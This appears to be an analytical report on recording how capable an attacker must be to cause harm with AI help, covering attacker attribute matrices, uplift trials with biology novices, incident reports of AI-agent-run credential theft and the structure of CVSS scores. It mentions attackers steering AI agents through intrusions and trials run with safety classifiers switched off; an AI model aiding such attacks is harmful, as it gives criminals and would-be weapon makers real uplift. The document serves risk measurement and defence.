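| T: time horizon | Under 24 hours | 24 hours to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

S describes how well someone can use, host or modify an AI model, although Zhang took its progression from the STIX skill levels. Skill at hacking or biology belongs under P, which Zhang defines as expertise the attacker has independently of what AI can provide. An analyst could therefore easily record the wrong skill by copying "expert" from a STIX record into S4.

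Zhang based the money bands on what attackers have spent, in 2026 dollars. The main source is Oftedal's 2015 study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000, which puts them in F3. Ransomware campaigns by the Conti group fall in F4. The sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million and falls in F5. Zhang then checked the bands against current prices for things such as AI subscriptions, computing hardware and laboratory space. The top band rests on very few cases, and Zhang calls it preliminary.

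The time bands have weaker support. For physical attacks, Zhang uses a 2017 study by Smith, Gruenwald and Damphousse of 1,360 US terrorism cases, only 272 of which had usable dates. About 5% of the attackers in those 272 cases planned for less than a day, and a fifth planned for no more than ten days. Zhang reports that the middle half took between 20 and about 95 days, but then contradicts this by dividing the cases into quarters at 20, 95 and 285 days. That division would make 95 days the median and extend the middle half to 285 days.

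For hacking, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders were inside a network before anyone noticed. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less. These figures leave out preparation time and depend partly on how alert the victim was. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an attack and treats them as rough guides. For a taxonomy, it is safer to record the number of days or dollars and work out the band from that, so that an $8,000 attack can be placed in Zhang's bands, RAND's or anyone else's.

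### What "moderately capable" would hide

Zhang works through two profiles. One is [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone with very little money, has access to a shared university laboratory, and has been pursuing the plan for several months. The other is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2], a group of five criminals who want money within days, know how to work with AI and can pay for tools, but know little about their target.

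The researcher and the criminals need different things from a model, but an overall label or score would hardly separate them. Many people would call both "moderately capable", and their tier numbers add up to 13 for the researcher and 15 for the criminals. The researcher already has much of the relevant knowledge and might want help with planning and logistics, so Zhang suggests testing models on planning tasks, with trained biologists as participants. The criminals lack knowledge, so Zhang would test whether a model speeds up research on a target and reduces the expertise a particular attack takes.

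The difference matters just as much for an attacker threshold. Suppose an entry requires P4, I2 and T4, and only the lowest tier of everything else. The researcher is one tier short on knowledge, and the criminals are two tiers short on both knowledge and time. If a model lowers the knowledge requirement to P3, the researcher can carry out the harm but the criminals still can't. If the entry had instead required "a highly capable attacker", readers couldn't have told from it which of them the model had helped.

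With separate attributes, unlike with a ladder, there may be no single "least capable attacker". A network intrusion might be possible for a proficient person with three weeks and $1,000, and also for a novice with two days and $50,000 to spend on an AI agent. Neither needs less than the other in every respect. The entry should list both as separate routes, and an attacker can cause the harm if they meet every requirement of at least one route. The maintainers can drop a route when another is at least as easy in every respect and easier in at least one. Zhang's matrix allows 12,500 profiles (five attributes with five tiers and one with four), but an entry will rarely need more than a few routes.

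### Words and observable criteria

Descriptive labels are quick to write but hard to apply consistently. Zhang found that AI developers use terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" in their policies without defining them. A label's rank can also change between versions of a vocabulary. In STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, "innovator" was the highest level, for people with deep technical knowledge who are largely responsible for discovering unknown flaws. The later vocabulary puts "strategic" above it. Anyone comparing an old record with a new one has to know which version each analyst used.

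The obvious remedy is to define levels by what people can observe, such as the number of people, days and dollars involved, or whether the attacker owns or borrows the laboratory. Skill is harder to observe because AI has made some of the old signs unreliable. An attack through a previously unknown flaw used to be decent evidence that the attacker was an innovator. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a project in which AI agents working together found 203 such flaws in open-source software. An analyst who sees such an attack today can't tell whether the attacker understands the flaw.

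A usable criterion for skill has to specify what the person can do without AI, as Zhang's P attribute does. "Can find and fix a fault in this procedure unaided" is a better definition than "expert", and evaluators can check it before they give a participant the model. Zhang's S tiers will need revising more often. They distinguish advanced users by their ability to connect models to other tools and run tasks with many steps, but a coding agent now does much of that for anyone who installs it.

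Even careful definitions leave room for disagreement, and both of Zhang's own examples contain a doubtful rating. Zhang rates the researcher S2, which means running one's own model, but describes them as having minimal experience beyond basic consumer interfaces, which sounds like S1. Zhang rates the criminals I3, which requires infrastructure they own and control, but says they rent it. Zhang designed the tiers, so other people will probably disagree more about how to apply them.

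Zhang doesn't report any test of whether different raters would give the same attacker the same code. The matrix is a master's capstone project, and Zhang judged its quality alone, using a published checklist for designing taxonomies. The six attributes are still a reasonable choice because they cover more of what an entry needs than any of the other schemes. Maintainers can test them in an afternoon by having three colleagues code the same ten incidents separately, then adding an example to the definition wherever the codes differ. Common Criteria evaluators already use such examples. IPA, a Japanese government agency, publishes a guide with concrete attack scenarios and the attack potential calculated for each, and *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also includes sample ratings.

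### Whether to record skill at all

Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with risk (0.28), which raises doubts about keeping a field for skill. RAND's research seems to support those doubts. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several ways of stealing AI research secrets as feasible even for OC1 attackers. These included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees, which work mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

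But Anthropic's correlation is about the skill attackers have, while the field in a taxonomy entry records the skill a harm requires. Suppose an intrusion requires skill at level 4 on a five-level scale, so an attacker at level 4 can carry it out but one at level 2 can't. If a model lowers the requirement to level 1, both can, and their skill is little guide to which of them is more dangerous. So one would expect a weak correlation after a requirement has fallen. A maintainer who had deleted the skill field would have no record that the requirement was ever higher.

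The correlation doesn't prove that the requirement fell, though. Anthropic could only study people who used Claude, and the most skilled attackers may have had less reason to use it. If a sample contains a narrow range of skill, skill will correlate weakly with almost anything. RAND's finding is easier to interpret because it concerns particular methods of attack, and OC1 is the right value for the entry on an exposed password.

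The objection is correct about ranking attackers. Security teams should no longer decide which intruder to investigate first by how skilled each one seems. Required skill is also difficult to observe. Maintainers must infer it from the least skilled people known to have succeeded, in trials or in real attacks, but someone less skilled may be able to succeed and not have tried. The recorded requirement is therefore an upper limit on the skill actually needed.

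Some harms probably still require a lot of skill. Zhang cites a 2014 study by Ouagrham-Gormley that identified hands-on know-how, which people don't pick up from reading, as a binding constraint on biological weapons programmes. If maintainers dropped the skill field because it had become uninformative for hacking, they would also lose it for the harms where it may matter most.

### A recommended entry

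The format below combines Zhang's attributes with the requirement-first approach of Common Criteria. The example is the network intrusion used earlier, with invented values.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and success rate | The outcome that counts, and how often an attempt must succeed | Copying files out of a medium-sized company's network, in at least 1 attempt in 10 |
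| Routes | For each route: people, knowledge without AI, skill with AI, equipment and access, money, time | A: one proficient person, no AI skill, own equipment, $10,000, three weeks. B: one novice who can prompt an agent, a laptop, $2,000, one week |
| Discovery or repetition | Whether the attacker must find a new flaw or can reuse a known one | Both routes reuse published flaws |
| Tools assumed | Software and models, with version, price and release conditions | A: free hacking tools. B: the same tools and a named agent hosted by its developer |
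| What the model supplies | Which steps, and whether the model explains them, does them or coordinates them | B: runs the commands after the break-in and chooses the next step |
| Hardest remaining step | What still stops weaker attackers | B: getting a first working password |
| Evidence | Trial, real incident or expert opinion, with a reference | A: incident reports. B: one trial with 40 novices |
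| Confidence | High, medium or low, with the reason | A: high. B: low, because the practice network had no active defenders |
| Dates | When the values were true, and when someone last checked them | A: true in January 2024, checked June 2026. B: true and checked in June 2026 |

The date of the last check has to be recorded separately from the date of the last edit. Otherwise a small correction can make an old rating look current, as in CAPEC's entry on cryptanalysis.

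Each route needs its own evidence and confidence rating because both can vary a lot between routes in the same entry. RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking methods and about less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, recruiting insiders and what states can do, so an entry that relies on expert opinion in those areas should rarely have a high confidence rating. When experts called a method infeasible for a type of attacker but documented cases showed such attackers using it, RAND sensibly followed the documented cases.

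The row on what the model supplies is the most useful one when something changes, though it is also the most likely to look optional. If a later model can also obtain the first password, a maintainer can see at once that attackers no longer have to do Route B's hardest step themselves, and that the route needs retesting. If the developer blocks this use of its agent and no other model can replace it, the maintainers mark Route B as closed and record the date. Route A remains open, and the attacker threshold goes back up.

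## Measuring how far a model lowers a threshold

In the example entry, Route B lets a novice with an AI agent copy files out of a company's network in at least 1 attempt in 10. The evidence is one trial with 40 novices. Whether 40 are enough depends on what the maintainers are trying to estimate.

### The quantity to estimate

For one route, the attacker threshold is

S(r, t) = min { s : P(success | s, r, T(t)) ≥ p }

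The threshold is the lowest skill tier at which someone with given resources, using the tools available on a given date, has at least a chosen probability of success.

- **s** is the skill tier, meaning what the attacker can do without AI.
- **r** is the route's resources: people, money, time, equipment and access. An entry with two routes has two values of S.
- **T(t)** is every tool the attacker could get on date t, at that date's prices and release conditions.
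- **Success** is the outcome the entry names, such as files leaving the network. A correct answer to a question about networks doesn't count.
- **P** is the chance that a person at tier s would succeed if they tried. It doesn't depend on how many people would try.
- **p** is the success rate the maintainers have chosen. No experiment can tell them what it should be.

If no tier reaches p, the entry should say so.

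Most trials aim to measure uplift, which here is the difference between P with the model and P without it. But the threshold depends on the level people reach with the model, so uplift can be large without changing the threshold.

### When a trial result moves an entry

The figures below are invented. They give the chance that one attempt at the network intrusion succeeds, with the same money and time in every case.

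| Skill without AI | No model | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Some training | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Proficient | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| Expert | 50% | 60% | 60% |

With p set at 10%, the threshold without a model is "proficient". Model A makes novices four times as likely to succeed and proficient people twice as likely, but the threshold stays at "proficient". Model B lowers it two tiers, to "novice". If the maintainers had set p at 3%, the threshold would have started at "some training", and model A would have lowered it to "novice". The maintainers therefore have to choose p before they see any results.

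Real trials add sampling error. Suppose 5 of the 40 novices in the Route B trial succeeded. Their 12.5% success rate is above 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 26%, so the true rate could easily be below p. If 12 had succeeded, the interval would run from about 18% to 45%, leaving little doubt that the true rate was above p. Small trials can therefore show whether a tier's success rate is far above or far below p. When the rate is close to p, even a trial of 400 novices may not be enough, since 50 successes would give an interval of roughly 10% to 16%.

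Maintainers don't have to test every tier, because more skilled people rarely do worse. They can start with the tier just below the recorded one and test lower tiers only if that one reaches p.

### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised uplift trial | How often a certain kind of person succeeds with and without a model, within the trial's time and budget | Other kinds of people, later models, and any steps the organisers left out |
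| Automated test | What a model can do alone, soon after its release and as often as evaluators like | Whether a novice could get the same out of it |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether a route exists, and where the model's help breaks down | How often a less skilled person would succeed |
| Structured expert judgement | A rough probability for steps that nobody can safely test | Whether the experts are right |
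| Report of a real attack | That somebody caused the harm against real defences | Failed attempts, the attacker's skill, and what would have happened without AI |

Only a trial directly estimates P for a chosen skill tier, so the two largest public trials with biology novices matter a lot. They appeared in the same month, and their results seem to conflict.

### Two trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. A random 77 of them could use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together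 stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the LLM group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

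The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish. So few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report the second trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (This is not the Zhang who designed the six-attribute matrix.) The team, mainly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without LLMs.

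Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. They describe the novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs beat experts without them. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

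### Why both results can be right

Both teams used the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models doesn't explain the gap.

The computer trial counted a correct answer as success, while the laboratory trial required participants to get every core task right, including several that depend on practised manual skill and observation. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both trials, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

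Time probably mattered too. The laboratory participants had 39 four-hour sessions, long enough for someone with a search engine to find what an LLM would have provided early on. One result from the computer trial fits this explanation. LLMs helped on every problem set except one, where all participants had been given the key scientific paper and didn't have to search for it.

Bad advice, as well as lack of practice, held novices back in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues noticed the same thing in the DNA assembly task, where LLM users submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have spotted the mistakes. The distinction matters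 for a taxonomy because a better model removes the barrier of bad advice but mostly doesn't make up for a lack of practice.

The two completion rates from the laboratory are the most useful numbers for an attacker threshold, more useful than the difference between them. If maintainers had set p at 5% and the harm consisted only of the core tasks, the observed rate for novices would already have reached p with the internet alone. If they had set p at 10%, neither group would have reached it. Neither conclusion is firm, because the 95% intervals run from about 2% to 13% with LLMs and from about 3% to 14% without. Causing the real harm is also harder than completing the trial, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and never asked participants to combine the steps into one project.

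### Evidence on newer models

The models in both trials are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes improvements between two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its test has 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data, such as ambiguous images and results from failed experiments. Novices in mid-2025 could have benefited from that kind of help. Neither study tested novices using a 2026 model at a laboratory bench, so both are reasons to repeat the trial but cannot replace it.

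A newer trial design would make repeats easier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, piloted it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had AI, randomly assigned as either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours of their own working time to make a piece of AI training software run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

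Improving software is not an attack, so the figure itself doesn't belong in a harm taxonomy. But the design is useful because it compares two models and so doesn't need an AI-free group, which is increasingly hard to maintain. Hong and colleagues had to block AI at the network level, including search engine summaries, and four people in the internet group still reported using it occasionally. A trial that compares two models measures only the change from one to the next, so maintainers also need to know the success rate with the older model.

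### Tests without novices

Automated tests gave a misleading picture of what novices could do in the laboratory. A METR post (2026) by one of the laboratory trial's organisers reports that in early 2025 o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, novices with o3 and several other models finished the core tasks no more often than novices with a search engine.

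Part of the loss happens between the model and its user. In the computer trial, the best model working alone scored 0.605 on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, while novices using models scored 0.422. Novices ask the wrong questions or distrust correct answers. An automated test of a chatbot is therefore likely to overstate how much the model helps novices.

If an AI agent carries out a whole intrusion after one short instruction, its user has little opportunity to hinder it, so P is nearly the same for every skill tier. For such harms, which are mostly in hacking, an automated test on a realistic practice network can be better evidence than a trial with people.

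Expert red-teaming is most informative about expert attackers. Zhang, the designer of the matrix, notes that the results are sensitive to who is on the team and what resources they have. A virologist can tell a good suggestion from a bad one and will push a model much further than a novice would. If the experts fail, that is fairly strong evidence that novices would fail too, but if they succeed, it remains unclear whether attackers in the lower tiers could do the same.

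Forecasts are the easiest evidence to gather, and the laboratory trial provided a rare chance to check some. Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, and the predicted difference between the groups was badly wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. Some of that is learning from data, but some may just be people moving towards the group, so maintainers shouldn't take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Expert judgement is still the only option for some terms, such as the chance that a novice could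 get hold of restricted materials.

### Which attacker a result speaks for

When organisers choose a trial's participants and conditions, they also choose, often unintentionally, which attacker the result describes. The laboratory participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biology-related subjects. They worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and could not ask another person for help. On the six attributes, they represent an attacker with little prior knowledge, no organisation, privileged access to equipment and one to six months. The trial provides no evidence about money, because participants paid for nothing. It also provides little evidence about a group of four friends, or about someone who has spent a year learning to get good answers out of LLMs, since participants had only four hours of training in using them.

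A description of the result should also include which safeguards were in place. Hong and colleagues switched off their models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so their result applies to an attacker who has found a way around them. That may be a reasonable assumption for mid-2025 models, since 89.6% of the people with LLMs in the computer trial gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards on the models they used.

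For agents, the equivalent choice is the token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write during a task. Tokens, the fragments of words that models process, cost money, so the cap is in effect a limit on the attacker's spending. Suppose (again with invented figures) that an agent completes an intrusion in 5% of runs with $50 of tokens, 12% with $500 and 30% with $5,000. With p at 10%, an attacker with $500 can cause the harm and one with $50 can't. An evaluator who tested only up to $50 would report no change. Evaluators should publish the success rate at several budgets, and if it is still rising at the largest one, they should say that an attacker with more money would probably succeed more often.

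The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts, and about an 87% chance in 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A hundred attempts is realistic for someone attacking a copy of the target's software at home. On a live network, defenders may notice the third attempt, in which case even five is a high estimate.

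List prices are only a rough guide to what criminals can afford, because some steal access to AI models. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intruder who used a victim's cloud account to run models at the victim's expense. Theft like this can give an attacker with little money the token budget of a well-funded one.

Evaluators could make these choices sensibly if policies described the attacker in enough detail. Among the policies Zhang surveyed, the AI company Magic's comes closest, describing someone at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. An evaluator can recruit participants and set a budget from that description, but not from the phrase "low-skilled actor".

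### What Google reported in September 2026

The clearest case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026), a report on how attackers use AI, is a mass theft of login credentials. An attacker who wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud servers, then planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents fixed errors and switched internet addresses without help, and the campaign compromised thousands of credentials. Attacks this fast and large usually come from larger groups with more resources.

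The SecurityWeek headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* suggests that AI has lowered the threshold for attackers. That is a fair reading for the time and people an attack requires, but probably not for the skill. SecurityWeek identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group that writes its own malware and has been compromising widely used software repositories since March 2026. If that is correct, the attackers were already capable and became much faster. ITPro does not name the attacker, and if the attacker's identity is unknown, nobody outside Google can judge how skilled they were.

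The effects were smaller in other areas. Mitchell reports that AI had made online influence operations more productive at tasks such as translation and inventing personas, but hadn't brought a major advance.

Incident reports like this one leave out most of the formula's inputs. They rarely count failed attacks, so a success rate usually can't be calculated. They also can't show what the same attacker would have done without AI. According to CyberInsider, Google's evidence came from investigations by its security firm Mandiant, its tracking of known groups and activity its own platforms detected. An attacker who ran a downloaded model against a small firm that never called in Mandiant would probably not appear in that evidence. The reports are also late. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* notes that the September report covers the second quarter, so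 its cases were between ten weeks and five months old when it was published.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on the GTG-1002 case, is unusual because it gives something like a success rate. The group went after about 30 targets, with a handful of confirmed break-ins. But the group was well resourced, so its success doesn't show how weak an attacker could be and still do the same.

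An attacker's skill is the hardest thing to infer from an incident. For its study of banned accounts, Anthropic had Claude grade each attacker's sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, which is reasonable but can confuse the person's ability with the model's. Biographical details help only a little. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for producing exploits, but they could have been novices or very skilled.

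In its next report, in November, Google went further, warning that automated hacking systems could open attacks to criminals with limited technical expertise, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). But Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers were still mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. The company didn't disclose how many organisations one of the systems had successfully attacked.

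### When the evidence conflicts

Many conflicts between results disappear once maintainers express each result in the formula's terms. The two biology trials differ in what counts as success. A failure with 2025 models and a success with 2026 models differ in T(t), and maintainers should use the later result for the current value. Results can contradict each other only if their terms match, and averaging results with different terms would produce a number that doesn't describe any attacker.

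A trial in which novices succeed also deserves more weight than one in which they fail. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If novices reach p in a sound trial, the threshold is no higher than "novice", even if many other novices have failed with worse tools or less time.

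Maintainers should change the recorded value when people at a lower tier have caused the harm, or have completed the hardest remaining step and are known to be able to complete the others. The lower bound of the confidence interval for their success rate should be at least p, and they must have used only tools and resources that the route allows. One good trial is enough evidence. For a harm that an agent carries out alone, an automated test under realistic conditions is also enough.

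An entry should give a range of skill tiers when the evidence is direct but too weak to choose between them. With 5 successes among 40 novices, Route B's skill requirement would be "novice to proficient", and people who design safeguards should plan for the novice. The low end of the range needs direct evidence too. If it were the lowest tier nobody had ruled out, nearly every entry would soon start at "novice", which would make the field useless.

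All other evidence, such as a high score on a test of chatbot answers, a red team's success, a forecast, or an incident whose attacker nobody can identify, justifies only a note of uncertainty. The maintainers keep the value unchanged, lower the confidence rating and record which measurement would settle the question. If they don't record the measurement, the note may remain unresolved for years.

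Under this rule, an entry that listed laboratory training as a requirement for a biological harm in early 2025 would keep that value today, with low confidence and a note that a new laboratory trial with 2026 models is needed. If an entry for mass credential theft had recorded a team working for several weeks, its skill field would only gain a note. Its time field would become a range starting at six hours, because one documented campaign took that long and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

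## How CVSS separates lasting facts from changing ones

The skill needed for an attack can change within months when a new model comes out, while the description of the harm may stay correct for decades. If maintainers recheck every field on the same schedule, they will waste effort on some and neglect others. CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, has separated lasting information from changing information since at least version 2, which Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky describe in a guide. The non-profit FIRST (Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams) owns the system and released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023.

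### Four groups of metrics

An analyst scores a flaw by choosing a value for each of several metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the official specification, sorts the metrics into four groups.

| Group | What it records | Who fills it in | Affects the score? | Changes over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How an attacker exploits the flaw, and the damage (11 metrics) | Usually the product's maker | Yes | No |
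| Threat | Exploit Maturity: whether exploits or attacks are known | The organisation using the product | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental | The user's own defences, and how much the system matters to them | The organisation using the product | Yes | When the user's systems change |
| Supplemental | Extra context, such as danger to people | Usually the maker, if it wants to | No | FIRST sets no rule |

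Base values describe the flaw itself. If a flaw lets a stranger take over a server without a password, that stays true as long as anyone runs that version, so the software's maker can publish the values once for all its customers. Whether criminals are using the flaw can change overnight, and whether the server sits behind a firewall depends on the customer.

If nobody fills in Exploit Maturity, the calculation assumes that attackers are using the flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* estimates that only 3 to 5% of published flaws have known exploits, so most Base scores err on the high side. FIRST asks people to label scores by the groups they used, such as CVSS-B for Base alone and CVSS-BT for Base and Threat, so that readers can tell a worst-case score from a refined one.

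### What the analyst assumes about the attacker

Analysts must assume that the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability" and advanced knowledge of the target, including its usual configuration and built-in defences. Under version 3, analysts originally had to assume only that the attacker had already found the flaw. FIRST added advanced knowledge of the target in version 3.1.

Under FIRST's rules, analysts rate an exploit's complexity as Low if it works every time, whatever the attacker's knowledge or capabilities, and they ignore how long the attack takes. An exploit that took a leading expert six months to write can therefore get the same Base values as one that took a student an afternoon. This keeps Base scores stable when AI helps novices, but it also means they can't show who is able to carry out the attack.

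CVSS accounts for attacker skill through the Exploit Maturity metric. FIRST explains that easy-to-use public exploit code adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers. This is close to the idea of an attacker threshold, and FIRST put the metric in the group whose values change over time.

### How CVSS has recorded difficulty

Version 2's Access Complexity metric combined technical obstacles with whether a victim had to do something, such as open a file. Version 3.0 renamed it Attack Complexity and moved the victim's actions into a separate metric. It also introduced Privileges Required, which measures the access an attacker needs beforehand. Version 3.1 kept these metrics.

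Version 4.0 split Attack Complexity again. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that a rating of High had covered different kinds of obstacles. Some programs shuffle where they keep data in memory, and an attacker has to engineer a way around that. Some flaws can be exploited only in the split second when two operations overlap (a "race condition"), and an attacker can keep trying. Both obstacles used to lower the score by the same amount. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get around, and a new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that happen to exist, such as the race.

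FIRST also renamed the Temporal group Threat and retired two of its three metrics. Remediation Level recorded whether a fix existed, and Report Confidence recorded how sure people were that the flaw was real. According to the user guide, each usually had the same value from one flaw to the next. The remaining metric, Exploit Code Maturity, became Exploit Maturity and now affects the score more. A new Supplemental metric, Automatable, records whether attackers can reliably automate an attack on many targets, from finding them to running the exploit.

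The recorded values show the split between Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements more clearly than the score does. In a worked example from FIRST, raising Attack Complexity to High lowers a score from 8.7 to 7.7. Adding an Attack Requirement then doesn't change the score, because the scoring method groups the two metrics and distinguishes only between no obstacle and at least one.

That method relies on expert opinion. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 sets, asked volunteer experts which sets were more severe, and ranked them with the Elo algorithm used to rank chess players. Five members of the CVSS working group then marked where they would divide Low, Medium, High and Critical, and FIRST averaged their answers. The scores therefore depend partly on how much experts thought each obstacle mattered in about 2023.

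### One flaw in two versions

CVE-2022-26134 is a flaw in Confluence, a program that companies use for internal documents. (CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue that gives each known flaw its identifier.) A stranger could send the server a specially written request and run commands on it. An unofficial guide, *v3.1 vs v4.0*, gives the Base values in both versions as vector strings, which are compact records of every value chosen. The table splits each string into three parts, which analysts write on one line with slashes between them:

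| Part of the string | Version 3.1 (score 9.8) | Version 4.0 (score 9.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Version label | `CVSS:3.1` | `CVSS:4.0` |
| How the attack works | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N` | `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N` |
| Damage | `S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H` | `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N` |

Both strings record that the attacker works over a network (AV:N), faces no defence that takes effort to bypass (AC:L), and needs no account (PR:N) or help from a victim (UI:N). The new string adds that no special conditions apply (AT:N). Confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High in both, because the attacker can read, change or shut down everything. S:U in the old string means the damage stays within the flawed system. Version 4.0 expresses this with the three values that begin with S.

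Version 3.1 calculates the score with a formula. The four values for how the attack works give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and the three values for damage give 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Version 4.0 instead looks up the score of the set that the flaw belongs to. The flaw is the same, so the half-point drop comes entirely from the change of method.

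Analysts can then add Exploit Maturity to the end of either string, for example as `/E:P`. These are the results when nothing else changes:

| Exploit Maturity | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw, or nobody has filled in the metric | 9.8 (Critical) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Only proof-of-concept code is public (E:P) | 9.3 (Critical) | 8.9 (High) |
| No known exploit or attack (E:U) | 9.0 (Critical) | 8.1 (High) |

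Attackers were already exploiting this flaw when it became public, so the lower two rows are hypothetical. They show that the changing metric affects the score more in version 4.0, where it moves the flaw out of the Critical band. It can change the score far more for a system with good defences. In another of FIRST's examples, the score falls from 5.4 to 2.0 when the analyst records that no exploit is known.

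### Version labels and old scores

"AC:H" has had a different meaning in each of three CVSS versions. In version 2 it meant high Access Complexity. In version 3.1 it could refer to a race condition, which version 4.0 records as AC:L with AT:P. Readers can't interpret a record without knowing its version, so FIRST treats a version 4.0 string without the "CVSS:4.0" prefix as invalid.

The label also means nobody has to convert old records. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, had included version 2 scores since 2007 and stopped producing new ones on 13 July 2022, according to its *Retirement of CVSS v2* (2022). Version 3.0 was seven years old by then. The NVD kept the existing scores, and timed the change to follow the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose policies had relied on version 2 scores. The security company Veracode set 1 April 2024 as the end of version 2 in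 its products, according to its *FAQs for CVSS v2 Customers* (2023).

New versions also spread slowly. NVD's *Status Update, CVSS v4.0 and CISA ADP Support* (2024) announced support for version 4.0 eight months after its release. GitLab's plan *CVSS 4.0 support* describes a software development platform that still showed only version 2 and 3 scores. People therefore have to read scores from several versions at once for years.

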